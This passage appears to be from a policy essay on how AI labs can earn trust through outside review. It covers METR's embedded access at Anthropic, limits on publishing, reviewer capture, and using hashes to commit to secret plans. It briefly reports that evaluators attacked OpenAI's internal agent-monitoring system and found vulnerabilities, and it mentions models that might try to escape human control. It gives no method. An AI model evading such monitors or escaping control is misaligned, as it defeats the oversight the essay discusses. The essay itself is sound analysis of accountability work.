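Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

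Other evaluators get less:

| Tier | Access | Freedom to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

The right to publish was the hardest part to agree on. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access.

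OpenAI had made less visible progress. By mid-October it had not presented its own plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It did let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring internal agents, and METR reported on 22 October that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities. This usefully tested one safeguard, but evaluators with employee-like access could choose what to look at next.

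It is too early to judge the new arrangement at Anthropic. The Anthropic reviews that METR published in October and November began under older terms, so they don't show whether the company will keep its redactions narrow.

### What makes a review credible

**Who chooses and pays the reviewer.** Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic will, however, pay the consulting firm Accenture, even though Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money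 by helping businesses use AI, which gives it a further reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make it.

**What the reviewer may examine.** A company can get a favourable review by asking a narrow question. METR's reviews of Anthropic examined claims about existing models. None assessed a plan for superintelligence, so "METR agrees that the risk is low" does not mean that METR approved Anthropic's long-term plan. Having few reviewers also limits what a review can cover. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, get teams of resident examiners.

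A company's veto over what reviewers publish does harm even if the company never uses it, because the public can't tell how many reviews, if any, it has blocked, and reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid it. Companies can give up the veto and still keep their secrets. In METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, although METR warned that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

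Anthropic's published terms let METR criticise a training run but not halt one. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR's most powerful option is to tell the public that something is wrong, which will help only if the public, the board or a government then acts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on actual decisions.

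Reviews differ so much on these points that the public learns little from the word "audited". A January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, led by Miles Brundage, would grade audits on four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's 2025 review would rank near the bottom of such a scale because it relied heavily on Anthropic answering honestly. A lab that says outsiders have checked its plan should say how rigorous the check was.

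### Publishing a hash of a secret plan

A lab can also prove that it has a written plan without showing it to anyone, by publishing a hash of the plan. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a string of 256 binary digits. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.

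The lab would proceed like this:

1. It adds a long random number r to the end of its plan P and calculates h = SHA-256(P followed by r).
2. It publishes h somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. Later it reveals P and r. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is h.

The random number r prevents guessing. Suppose the secret is a lab's one-sentence plan to stop if a model scores above some whole percentage on a test. Without r, an outsider who guessed the wording could calculate the hash for all 101 possible thresholds and see which one matched.

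To cheat, the lab would need to prepare two different plans with the same hash. The best known general method takes about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts. At 10^21 attempts a second, that would take about 11 billion years.

A matching hash proves that the text existed by the date the lab published the hash and that nobody has changed it since. This would be useful for stopping conditions, because the lab could later show that it hadn't secretly raised the threshold at which it promised to stop.

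The hash doesn't show whether the plan is good, since any document can be hashed. The lab could also ignore its plan, refuse to reveal it, or publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal the one that looks best. A reviewer could help with this last problem by publishing the hash of the document they read, so that the lab couldn't later claim the reviewer had approved a different one. The lab could also publish a separate hash for each layer, which would let it reveal its stopping condition after an incident while keeping its methods secret.

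### Objections to relying on reviewers

The most obvious worry is capture, where reviewers come to favour the company they review. METR's reviewers need Anthropic's continued cooperation, they share many of its staff's concerns, and some will now work in its offices.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a silent lab's plan is sound. A reviewer then approves it. If the reviewer approves 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones, the chance that the plan is sound rises to

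(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 67%.

If the reviewer has been captured and approves 80% of unsound plans, approval raises the chance that a plan is sound only from 40% to 43% (0.36 / 0.84), so it is very little evidence that the plan is sound.

Outsiders can't observe these rates directly, but a reviewer's past criticism gives some idea of them. METR has said that one of Anthropic's reports didn't support its conclusion and that the company may have crossed a threshold. This is evidence that METR hasn't been captured so far, but it doesn't show what METR would do if an unfavourable review might end its access to every major lab.

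Confidential review also requires the public to trust the reviewer, instead of relying on the lab alone. This is still an improvement if the reviewer has less to gain than the lab from a favourable result and has a reputation to lose.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety. Companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Unlike financial auditors, who apply rules that their whole profession has already debated, AI reviewers mostly have to rely on judgement. Other experts can't improve that judgement, or turn it into standards, without seeing the evidence behind it.

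She is right about the state of the science, and even a few well-chosen reviewers can share a blind spot, a risk the Berkeley physicists took with their ignition calculation. Labs therefore have a reason to publish as much of the argument as possible and reserve confidential review for the rest. Apollo's proposal to build evaluations around specific safety claims would help, provided the lab also published those claims.

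### Which reasons for secrecy survive

The danger of spreading information is a good reason not to publish parts of a plan, but a weaker reason to refuse a confidential review, because six people under a nondisclosure agreement are a much smaller risk than the whole internet. Some risk remains. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave them paid use of public AI models, and that in May others had tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near misses. For the most dangerous material, a lab could require reviewers to work on its premises and computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does.

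Concerns about spillover and competition also justify restricting who reviews a plan. McCandlish's argument justifies not showing other developers a roadmap to faster research, but a reviewer who doesn't build AI can read the roadmap without following it. Labs can reasonably exclude reviewers with a stake in a rival and restrict where reviewers work next. But SSI has let Nvidia see some of its research, so it can't use competition as a reason to refuse every outsider.

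Of the reasons for secrecy, freedom from outside pressure is the one confidential review threatens most directly. Publication exposes only what a company has written down, but an embedded evaluator may be in the room while staff are still arguing. Staff might become more guarded, as the Federal Reserve's committee members apparently did. A lab could reduce this effect by agreeing with reviewers that they won't identify who said what. It could also keep some early brainstorming private, as long as reviewers saw every decision to train or use a powerful model, the reasons for it, and any objections from staff.
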